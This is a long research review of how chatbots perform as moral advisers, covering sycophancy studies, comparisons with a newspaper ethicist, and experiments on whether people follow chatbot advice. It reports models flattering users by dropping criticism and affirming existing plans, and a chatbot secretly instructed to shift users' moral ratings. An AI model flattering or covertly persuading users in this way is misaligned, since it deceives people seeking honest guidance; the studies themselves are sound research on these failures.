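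Reddit's verdict may be mistaken, so Li, Menon and colleagues (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, 2026) compared each model's answers with its own. They asked each model to comment on the narrator of a post, then sent it the same post as though the user had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its criticisms when it addressed the user directly, GPT-5 dropped 40.6%, and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, information about the user's mood raised the share of dropped criticisms by another 17 to 25 percentage points. When the models went easier on the user, they mostly left out criticism and seldom praised the conduct outright, but a user who hears no criticism may well conclude that they did nothing wrong.

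In the most recent test, Klem and Peters (2026) gave chatbots each party's account of 1,000 conflicts and counted how often the same model answered "not the asshole" to both. Their paper, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, covers both the ordinary apps and the separate access that companies sell to developers, which most research uses.

| Model (spring 2026) | Cleared both sides, in the app | Cleared both sides, developer access |
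|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |

For three of the four, the version the public uses did worse than the version researchers usually test. The models had to answer with a bare verdict and could not say that nobody was at fault. If each narrator leaves out the worst of what they did, clearing both may even be a fair reading of each story. Either way, the problem for someone seeking advice is that the verdict depends on who tells the story.

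Anthropic's figures for real conversations are lower. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9% of the chats in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. Most of these users had presumably done nothing wrong, so Claude had less occasion to be sycophantic. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had given in to the user. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

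*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to disagree more may criticise users who did nothing wrong, and *FIGS* (2026) points out that a test which only penalises giving in will reward coldness. At present, though, models more often err by being too reassuring. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), an AI judge classed 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as mainly reassuring, compared with 46.2% of replies by people.

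### Talking like a judge

Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, object to asking chatbots for moral judgements at all. A person who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" assumes that it can make a moral judgement. They argue that making one requires values formed over a life among other people, so the question treats the chatbot as human.

They then tested whether chatbots correct this assumption by sending 690 simulated questions about minor personal conflicts to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models. No chatbot declined to judge on the ground that a program can't. Gemini gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while the other models more often offered perspectives without one. Gemini used words such as "I" or "we" in 84% of replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%, but GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest for warmth and human-like style.

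The argument is weaker than it seems, because someone can ask a chatbot who was wrong just to learn what most people would say. Ayad and Mitra measured only wording, not its effect on users. Still, phrases like "I understand" could strengthen a user's sense that the chatbot has a mind, whether or not its verdict is sound.

### Is a good answer enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether good answers alone, however many, could show that a chatbot is morally competent. Haas and colleagues think they could not. Their main worry, as Freire and colleagues summarise it, is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case (the "facsimile problem").

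The best argument for requiring understanding concerns cases that nobody has tested. Advice columns have often dealt with colleagues who cheat on expenses, and the standard reply is "talk to him first". Suppose, though, that the colleague's manager told the whole team to pad their claims to make up for a frozen travel budget. An adviser that understands why a private talk is usually wise will see that the manager is now the problem. An adviser that only repeats the standard reply will miss this, and its good record on ordinary cases would not have predicted the failure. This is why the group holds that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as quoted in UAB Reporter.

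The best reply is that this example is itself a test. If understanding affects advice, it must change the answer to some question, and researchers can ask that question. People judge their friends' moral sense in the same way, by what those friends say and do on many occasions, because nobody can inspect it directly. Once a model handles disguised, altered and unfamiliar cases well, any further requirement is irrelevant to whether people should take its advice.

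The reply seems right in principle for someone who only wants good advice. But it depends on models passing a range of tests, and they have not yet done so. Many of their verdicts change with the format of the question. Freire and colleagues also mention that a model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints. Familiarity can't remove this complication, because a user may not be dealing with one adviser whose habits she could learn.

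### Which confidence would be misplaced

The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and models can go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. These results therefore can't show whether high confidence in a later model is justified.

The office worker can be confident that a chatbot will agree with the public that padding expenses is wrong. But she would be mistaken to treat its reply as a measure of how serious most people think the offence is, or to treat its answer to a question that divides people as the common view.

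By the philosophers' standard, she would be wrong to assume that one ordinary answer covers everything relevant, though a model can list most of it if she asks.

A chatbot may give a different verdict when asked again, especially when nobody is clearly to blame, so it would be a mistake to treat its first answer as settled. She has some reason to trust that the model will pick out the main considerations even if she rambles, but much less reason to trust that its advice would have been different had she mentioned the junior colleague.

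Chatbots tend to flatter users, so their agreement is the least trustworthy part of a reply. If a user's message shows that she would rather not report her friend, and the chatbot recommends a private talk, she should not count that as a second opinion. If moral competence requires understanding, she could follow excellent advice and still be wrong to believe that the chatbot understands why it is good.

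## How people rate moral advice from chatbots

When people don't know who wrote a piece of moral reasoning, they often prefer a chatbot's version to a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. (The study's abstract gives a sample of 299, but the analysis covers 286.)

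Participants compared the passages on ten qualities and could say they had no preference. The table shows the number of pairs, out of ten, in which the average participant favoured GPT-4, minus the number in which they favoured the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
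| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Written by a better person | 1.1 |
| Less emotional | 0.3 |
| Less biased | 0.2 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

The last three leads were not statistically significant. For the ten qualities combined, Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = .64). That figure is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants (10.88 / √286), so it mainly measures how consistently people leaned the same way. The lean was modest, with the median participant favouring GPT-4 in only 1.4 more pairs out of ten.

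The students' passages were the best from a class of 68, while GPT-4's were its first attempts, which makes its lead more impressive. But GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer, and length alone raises people's confidence in chatbots' factual answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. The task was also easy, since almost everyone already sees why armed robbery is wrong, whereas the office worker wants advice on a case where loyalty and honesty conflict.

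Only seven of these participants guessed that a machine had written some of the passages, and more than half thought undergraduates had written them all. When they called an author virtuous, they were probably picturing a student rather than a chatbot.

Participants then learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and tried to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 82% depending on the act. Those who had recently used chatbots more were not detectably better at it. Participants' willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice averaged 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. So people can admire a chatbot's moral writing and still have a low opinion of chatbots as moral advisers.

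### Against a newspaper's ethicist

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 people rated explanations by GPT-3.5 above those of ordinary Americans, though by small margins.

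Participants in both studies could often tell which texts came from the AI. GPT-4o used moral and positive words more often than Appiah did, which could partly explain its higher ratings.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used the same column but tried to make GPT-4's writing more like Appiah's. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a style example and told it to write three or four paragraphs. They chose 20 letters that the *Times* published after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. In the Dillion study, GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns during training.

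One letter came from a man with a secret trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a hard-working doctor, thinks he is a consultant. GPT-4 replied that his secrecy had denied his spouse an informed choice about how much to work, and it praised his wish to be honest. It also assured him that his spouse loved him for who he was and not for his wealth. Nothing in the letter establishes this, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for insight.

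This comparison was a pilot for a larger experiment. Some raters rated the usefulness of single replies from 1 to 7, and others chose the more useful of two replies. The average scores below come from an earlier working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* by Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), and the percentages come from the published article.

| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices favouring GPT-4 |
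|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

Across all three groups, 57% of choices favoured GPT-4. The experts, who were academics, pastors and a rabbi, favoured it in 55.5% of their choices, which was not significantly different from an even split. That figure is based on 110 choices by about a dozen people. Its published margin of error, converted to percentages, runs from about 34% to 75%, so the experts could have a clear preference for either adviser.

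The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to this way of measuring quality. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. The timings in Terwiesch and Meincke's working paper support his objection. Online participants who compared two replies took a median of 29 minutes over about ten letters, or just under three minutes per letter. The two replies together averaged 666 words, which take about 2.8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so participants had almost no time to read the letter or think about it. The experts took a little over four minutes per letter.

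### Agreeing with whoever seems human

Participants in blind studies may still have suspicions about who wrote each answer, and these suspicions correlate with their opinions. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

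Another 230 people each read about 45 answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, earning five cents for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reasons. One group read answers by people and the older version and guessed right 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a second group that read answers by people and the newer version.

Participants agreed more with the human-written answers on the non-moral questions and more with the AI's answers on the personal dilemmas. In all three kinds of scenario, though, they agreed more with answers they believed humans had written than with those they attributed to the AI. They apparently liked the AI's answers to the hardest dilemmas but tended to credit answers they liked to humans.

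Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, possibly a form of favouritism towards one's own group. But someone who dislikes an answer may also conclude that a machine wrote it. Participants gave their guess and their opinion about the same answer, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

The preference for the AI on personal dilemmas was statistically clear only for the newer version, which approved of harming one person to save others even less often than the human respondents did. Readers who also reject pushing someone off a bridge may have preferred the AI for its verdict, whatever they thought of its reasoning.

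### Before reading, after reading, and without labels

Much of the research on algorithm aversion in moral matters is older than ChatGPT. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Meincke and colleagues point out that most such studies either described an imaginary algorithm or gave people a recommendation without its reasoning. A chatbot gives its reasons and leaves the decision to the user, so someone who wouldn't let a machine decide whether to report a friend might still want its advice.

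The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues comes closest to testing how exposure affects this aversion. They randomly divided 642 people into three groups, and each person considered five of the 20 letters to The Ethicist.

| Group | What they saw | What they were asked | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 people | The letter only | Whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
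| 211 people | The letter and both replies, with labels | Which reply was more useful to the letter writer | 46.8% |
| 212 people | The letter and both replies, without labels | Which reply was more useful to the letter writer | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question rather than from reading the advice. The first group said whom they would like to ask, while the second compared two texts.

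The change of question could explain the whole difference. Suppose 47 of every 100 people in the second group find the AI's reply more useful, but 20 of those 47 would still rather take their own problems to a person, who could ask about the details and take responsibility for the advice. If nobody else would choose the AI, only 27 of the 100 would have picked it on the first group's question, the same share as among people who had read nothing. Reading would then have changed nobody's preference. The true effect is probably between zero and the full 19 points, and the experiment can't narrow it further.

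The comparison between the second and third groups doesn't have this problem, because both groups read the same replies and answered the same question. Labels lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the drop shows that knowing who wrote moral advice can change people's opinion of it, which the guesses in the study by Garcia and colleagues could not show.

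Meincke and colleagues describe the results as algorithm aversion falling from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%. These figures are the shares of choices that went to the human, and the last one can't measure aversion to an algorithm because the participants didn't know which reply came from one. The 53.2% is close to an even split, so the evidence that some aversion remained comes from the effect of the labels.

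That effect may partly reflect respect for the human expert. Participants also rated each reply from 1 to 7. According to averages calculated from the published statistical model, labels lowered GPT-4's rating from about 5.05 to 4.90 and raised Appiah's from about 4.94 to 5.18. The drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant on its own, so people may have rewarded the columnist more than they penalised the machine. When the office worker consults her chatbot, she sees no columnist's reply that could benefit from a label.

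### Polished prose or good advice?

If reading the advice did raise people's opinion of the AI somewhat, the suspicion about the office worker suggests that polished prose was the cause. Chatbots write fluently whether or not their advice is sound, and participants had only minutes to examine it. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

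The more favourable reading is that people began with too low an opinion of the AI and corrected it when they saw good advice. The experts in the pilot, who should have been harder to impress than most people, rated GPT-4's replies about as useful as Appiah's. If the replies really were equally good, people who cared only about quality would have chosen the AI about half the time, and the group that read labelled advice came close to that. The AI also did worse among those who had read the replies for four of the 20 letters, including one about people who reserve spots on a beach and one about a reward for a stolen bike. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had given clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

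I don't think either reading is established. The experts' ratings aren't an independent measure of quality, because the experts read the same fluent prose as everyone else. The low starting point isn't necessarily prejudice, since there are good reasons to want a human adviser even if the AI's text is just as good.

Even if all 20 replies were excellent, they would not justify much confidence in the chatbot that wrote them. The researchers generated only one reply to each letter, so participants could not see whether GPT-4 would have advised the trust-fund husband differently if his spouse had written in. Tests of models' moral judgement have found this kind of inconsistency. Someone who correctly judges five replies to be good could still be wrong to conclude that a sixth will be good.

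An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the quality of the advice and the polish of the writing independently. For the expenses case, sound advice might recommend a private talk but add that the office worker must speak up at once if a junior colleague is about to take the blame. Flawed advice would not mention the junior colleague. A writer would prepare a smooth version and a plain, slightly clumsy version of each, keeping the length the same, and each participant would read one of the four.

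Imagine that the average ratings came out like this:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Flawed advice | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Here polish adds 0.8 points and soundness 0.2, so most of the chatbot's good impression would come from its prose. If soundness added 0.8 and polish 0.2, readers would mostly be responding to the advice. The researchers would also need to ask people, in the same words before and after the reading, whom they would consult about their next moral problem. Otherwise they would learn what people think of the text but not whether it changed their opinion of its author.

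Meincke and colleagues call for research that separates the quality of advice from its delivery. Garcia and colleagues partly did this by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's answers to sound more human, with simpler words, occasional typos and a limit of 120 characters. Participants who read the rewritten answers agreed with the AI and with people about equally often on the personal dilemmas, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI's advantage had depended on its language.

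The evidence for that is thin, though, because the older version's original answers had shown no statistically significant advantage on those dilemmas either. Cutting an answer to 120 characters also removes some of its reasons, so the shortening changed substance as well as polish. In the original answers, neither length nor typos predicted whether participants agreed, although both affected who they thought had written the answer.

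*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao independently varied a chatbot's style and its moral position. They had 447 people in China chat with a bot about personal stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm and used emojis with some people, and was formal and efficient with others. It then responded to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm.

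Style alone had little effect on how far people saw the bot as a moral agent or as capable of moral emotions. Its effect depended on whether it suited the situation. The warm bot seemed more trustworthy when little was at stake, but in life-and-death cases people saw more moral agency in the formal one, especially when it accepted the harm. This is some evidence against the idea that a pleasant manner inflates belief in a chatbot's morality in every situation. However, the bot's moral position is not a measure of the quality of its advice, since thoughtful people defend both positions. Comparing warm and formal styles also doesn't test the effect of polish, because a bot can write fluently in either.

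Like the office worker, participants in this experiment got help with an ordinary matter before they faced a moral question. But all of them had that first chat, which was about stress, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary help makes people trust a chatbot more on moral questions. Testing that would have required a comparison group that went straight to the dilemma.

### Five letters in one sitting

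In one session, participants in the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues saw replies to at most five letters about other people's problems. A year of use could have a larger effect, or the opposite one. For instance, the office worker may tire of the chatbot's stock phrases or notice that it praises every plan she proposes.

She will also see it make mistakes, at least in her emails. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithm outperforms a human. If this effect carries over from one task to another, an invented reference in a work document could make her trust the moral advice less. Nobody in the letters experiment had that experience, because the researchers showed participants no reply that they knew to be bad. The models are also old now. GPT-4's replies date from 2023, and newer chatbots may give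 better advice, more polished advice or both.

Participants in these studies also judged advice that somebody else had asked for. The researchers told them to imagine being the letter writer, but imagining a dilemma is different from facing it and hoping to hear that one need not report a friend. A letter writer may find a supportive reply wise even when it looks biased to an outsider, so outsiders' ratings could understate how much flattering advice appeals to its recipients.

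These ratings of a passage, a reply or a bot don't measure felt understanding, and the studies did not relate them to how well participants believed they understood chatbots. Terwiesch and Meincke asked how often people used ChatGPT, and about a third of their online participants used it regularly. But the pilot hid the labels, so even if these regular users had preferred GPT-4's replies, they might only have liked the kind of prose they were used to reading.

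To test whether the understanding gap matters, researchers would need to weaken people's sense that they understand chatbots, for instance with the explanation task, before asking them to judge advice labelled as coming from a chatbot or a columnist. If false understanding increases belief in the chatbot's moral competence, people who did the task should rate the chatbot's advice lower than a comparison group does, but should not rate the columnist's advice lower.

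## Whether people act on a chatbot's moral advice

People who read both often like a chatbot's moral advice as much as a columnist's, but they may not follow advice they like. The office worker might admire the reply about her friend and then ignore it, or think poorly of chatbots and still do what this one suggests. Stated trust is what people say about an adviser, such as that it is honest or competent. Reliance is how much the adviser changes their judgments or actions.

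People can do what an adviser recommends without relying on the advice. If the office worker had already decided on a private talk, the chatbot's recommendation did not change the decision. Researchers therefore need to know what people would have done otherwise, and they usually estimate this from a group that received different advice or none.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. They kept three of each and showed each participant one, along with a dilemma about either diverting a runaway trolley ("switch") or pushing a stranger into its path ("bridge"). Some participants read that the advice came from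 ChatGPT, while others read the same words attributed to a "moral advisor".

People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, most people agreed with whichever argument they had read. Whether the adviser was labelled a chatbot or a human made no significant difference, although the human adviser seemed to have somewhat more influence in the bridge version (p = .054).

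Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. This makes the results less certain, because people who rejected the advice might later misremember it as matching their own view. Excluding them would make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

Participants also seem to have underestimated the advice's effect. When asked whether they would have judged the same way without it, 80% said yes. The researchers checked this by comparing what the two groups said they would have thought. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 people approve of the sacrifice after reading an argument for it, and 30 of 100 after reading an argument against it. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should have approved about equally often without advice. If they say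 that 57 and 33 of them would have approved anyway, they are attributing only 6 points of the 30-point gap to the advice. The real answers had the same pattern, with a clear gap remaining in both dilemmas and under both labels. Some participants may have known that the advice had swayed them and not wanted to say so.

Everyone in this experiment received advice before judging the dilemmas, so it can't show which arguments changed people's judgements. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included a group in Japan that received no advice. In that group, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5% in the bridge version. Advice from ChatGPT or an expert shifted judgements of the switch version in both directions, but had no detectable effect on judgements of the bridge version. Perhaps advice has more influence when people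 are torn. That doesn't explain why advice influenced the Americans' judgements of the bridge version, and the two studies differed in country, wording and which participants they excluded.

### A recommendation with nothing behind it

In a follow-up with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice because its arguments convince them. Participants read a recommendation with or without a short justification, again attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. They accepted the advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whichever adviser they thought had given it.

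The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who has to choose between one death and five may welcome any answer, even from an adviser she doesn't think is wise, because it ends the deliberation and lets her share the blame. On this account, a coin might be nearly as useful to her as ChatGPT, and a change in her judgement after advice would not show that she believes the machine is competent. The working paper's title, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), made a stronger claim than the published title, which says only that ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgements.

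The result doesn't rule out belief in competence. Patients often follow a doctor's recommendation without asking for reasons because they think the doctor is competent, and people could be treating ChatGPT and the moral adviser the same way. To separate relief from this kind of deference, researchers have to vary how competent the adviser seems and see whether its influence changes.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did this with everyday problems, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger for $300. In their second experiment, 490 people in Britain first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI practical questions. It gave some of them sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as advising a person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try interpretive dance and potted plants.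 The researchers then showed participants advice they had prepared beforehand, presented as AdviceAI's, on the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car.

People who had received absurd answers rated AdviceAI as far less trustworthy than people who had received sensible ones did, but its moral advice influenced them just as much. On a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, selfish and altruistic advice moved people's judgements about 24 points apart after the sensible answers and 29 points apart after the absurd ones. The difference between 24 and 29 is within the margin of error.

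In a third experiment with 663 people, AdviceAI first gave everyone sensible answers and then recommended the selfish option. It gave good reasons, no reasons, or ridiculous ones involving sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. A recommendation without reasons moved judgements about 7 points towards selfishness. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, going by the published averages. Landes and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, but the true difference could also be larger. Ridiculous reasons moved judgements 7 points away from selfishness.

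Relief alone doesn't easily explain this, because someone who wanted any way out could also have taken the ridiculous advice. The laptop problem is also milder than a trolley problem, so people had less discomfort to escape. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

Ikeda's results fit the relief explanation better. People who generally find decisions difficult and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to report that advice had changed their answer, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Their trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, this analysis counted only influence people admitted to, and the American participants admitted to very little.

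### Higher ratings, similar donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to pay out any winnings accordingly, so participants had money at stake, unlike in a hypothetical trolley problem. Before making their final choice, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, while a third group received no advice. Of the 572 people in the sample, 423 decided how to split the money and the rest acted as advisers.

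| Adviser | People deciding | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 144 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | 129 | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that the effect of talking to ChatGPT instead of nobody lies between a £10 decrease and a £1 increase. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT made people much more generous, but the experiment can't exclude a drop of a third. The evidence of no difference is somewhat stronger for ChatGPT compared with the human advisers. The data were about five times as likely if the two had equal effects as under the alternative that Maier and colleagues assumed. For ChatGPT compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4.

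On scales from 1 to 7, people gave ChatGPT an average of 5.82 for rationality and the human advisers 4.45. For trustworthiness, which covered honesty, competence and loyalty, the averages were 5.64 and 4.35. Both gaps are nearly a full standard deviation. But the human advisers were strangers recruited from the same website, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. They are much easier to outscore than a trusted friend or a professional ethicist. Rating an adviser as rational is also different from rating it as a good judge of right and wrong.

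In the ChatGPT group, people who found it more trustworthy were only slightly more likely to say it had changed their minds (r = .17). The correlation was .42 among those with a human adviser, although the difference may be due to chance.

The most plausible reason donations were similar is that the advisers recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When asked for its own decision outside a conversation, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But it affirmed what participants already planned to do in 87% of its conversations with them, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

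An experiment like this would fail to detect an ordinary degree of reliance on the advice. ChatGPT's average suggestion was about £6 above the average donation people made without advice. If everyone had moved a third of the way towards the suggestion, the average donation would have risen by about £2, well within the margin of error. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If advice moves one person's donation from £10 to £35 and another's from £60 to £35, their average stays at £35.

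### Five minutes with a chatbot that wants a different answer

A chatbot that pushes for a particular answer can have a clearer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

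For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to persuade participants to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above 5, and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. For the other four acts, the control condition, a different chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

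| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved ratings by about half a point towards leniency and one and a quarter points towards strictness. The published effect sizes (Cohen's d, the change in standard deviations) are larger than these changes suggest. For leniency they are 0.83 right after the chat and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness they are 1.58 and then either 2.07 or 2.27, because the abstract and the text give different figures. Dividing the changes by the usual spread of the ratings gives about 0.6 and 0.7 for leniency and 0.95 both times for strictness. Teng and colleagues also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings right after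 the chat and at the follow-up did not differ significantly.

How long the effect lasted is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the small-talk acts that started above 5 from those that started below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, so drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. But by the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated small-talk acts had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered had barely changed. The researchers interpret this as the effect persisting, but it also means the gap between the two had narrowed, and they don't report how much of it was left.

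Small talk is also a weak comparison because participants in that condition did not spend five minutes thinking about the act. Some participants might have moderated an extreme rating after discussing the act with anyone, or after thinking about it alone. The measure is narrower than "moral values". Ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished did not differ overall from those in the control condition after two weeks.

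Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion, though equal ratings are only indirect evidence of that. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military decisions, found that shifts towards the advice were temporary and that people often returned to their initial preferences after hearing an alternative. The Hong Kong participants heard only one side during their chats, which may partly explain why their ratings didn't shift back.

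### Why influence appears in some studies and not others

| Study | Advice | Decision | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues (2023) | For or against, chosen by the researchers | Imagined deaths | Judgements followed the advice |
| Landes and colleagues | Selfish or altruistic, chosen by the researchers | Imagined everyday conflicts | Judgements followed the advice unless the reasons were absurd |
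| Teng and colleagues | Secretly aimed at changing the user's view | Ratings of other people's acts | Ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.25 points out of 9 |
| Maier and colleagues | Left to the chatbot, which mostly agreed with the user | A real split of a possible £97 | No detectable change in average donations |

The donation study differs from the others in the table in that real money was at stake and nobody told ChatGPT to favor a side. Either difference could explain its different result. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) that helps separate the two explanations. Its participants could gain money by lying, and advice that encouraged dishonesty made them more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human. So real money doesn't remove the influence of one-sided advice, at least when the advice points towards personal gain.

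The difference in advice is therefore the better explanation, although no study has varied both stakes and persuasive intent. If so, an ordinary chatbot may change the office worker's decision less than the trolley experiments imply, because it will probably support the plan she already prefers. It could still make her less likely to reconsider. Confidence in the donation decision did not differ significantly between the groups, but those participants were choosing an amount of money and did not risk losing a friend.

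### Experienced users and newcomers

None of these studies reports whether regular chatbot users followed the advice more than other people did. Neither paper by Krügel and colleagues has such an analysis. Maier and colleagues measured attitudes towards AI rather than use, and Ikeda measured trust in AI. Teng and colleagues did ask about use. Their participants had used generative AI for about 26 months on average, most of them several times a week, but the paper gives only these averages and doesn't relate them to persuasion. With 53 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .38 or larger.

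The first trolley experiment took place on December 21, 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for three weeks. Hardly any of the participants can have had long experience with it, yet they followed its advice about as readily as a moral adviser's. People therefore don't need everyday familiarity with a chatbot for it to influence their moral judgement, though familiarity could add to the influence.

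The practical answers in AdviceAI are the closest experimental equivalent to the office worker's emails. When the chatbot answered ordinary questions sensibly, people rated it as more trustworthy and said they were more willing to follow it, even after it had moved on to a moral problem. This gives some support to the idea that help with ordinary matters raises stated trust on moral ones. But the comparison was with a chatbot that gave nonsensical answers, so the higher ratings may have been reasonable. The office worker has more reason to worry about the chatbot's influence on moral judgements, and the sensible answers did not increase it.

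### Inferring belief from behaviour

People can follow an adviser they rate poorly. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read identical advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the human as more reliable, but the advice influenced their judgements equally under either label. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice. A change of judgement is therefore poor evidence that someone considers a chatbot morally competent, and suggests at most that they saw nothing obviously wrong with that particular advice.

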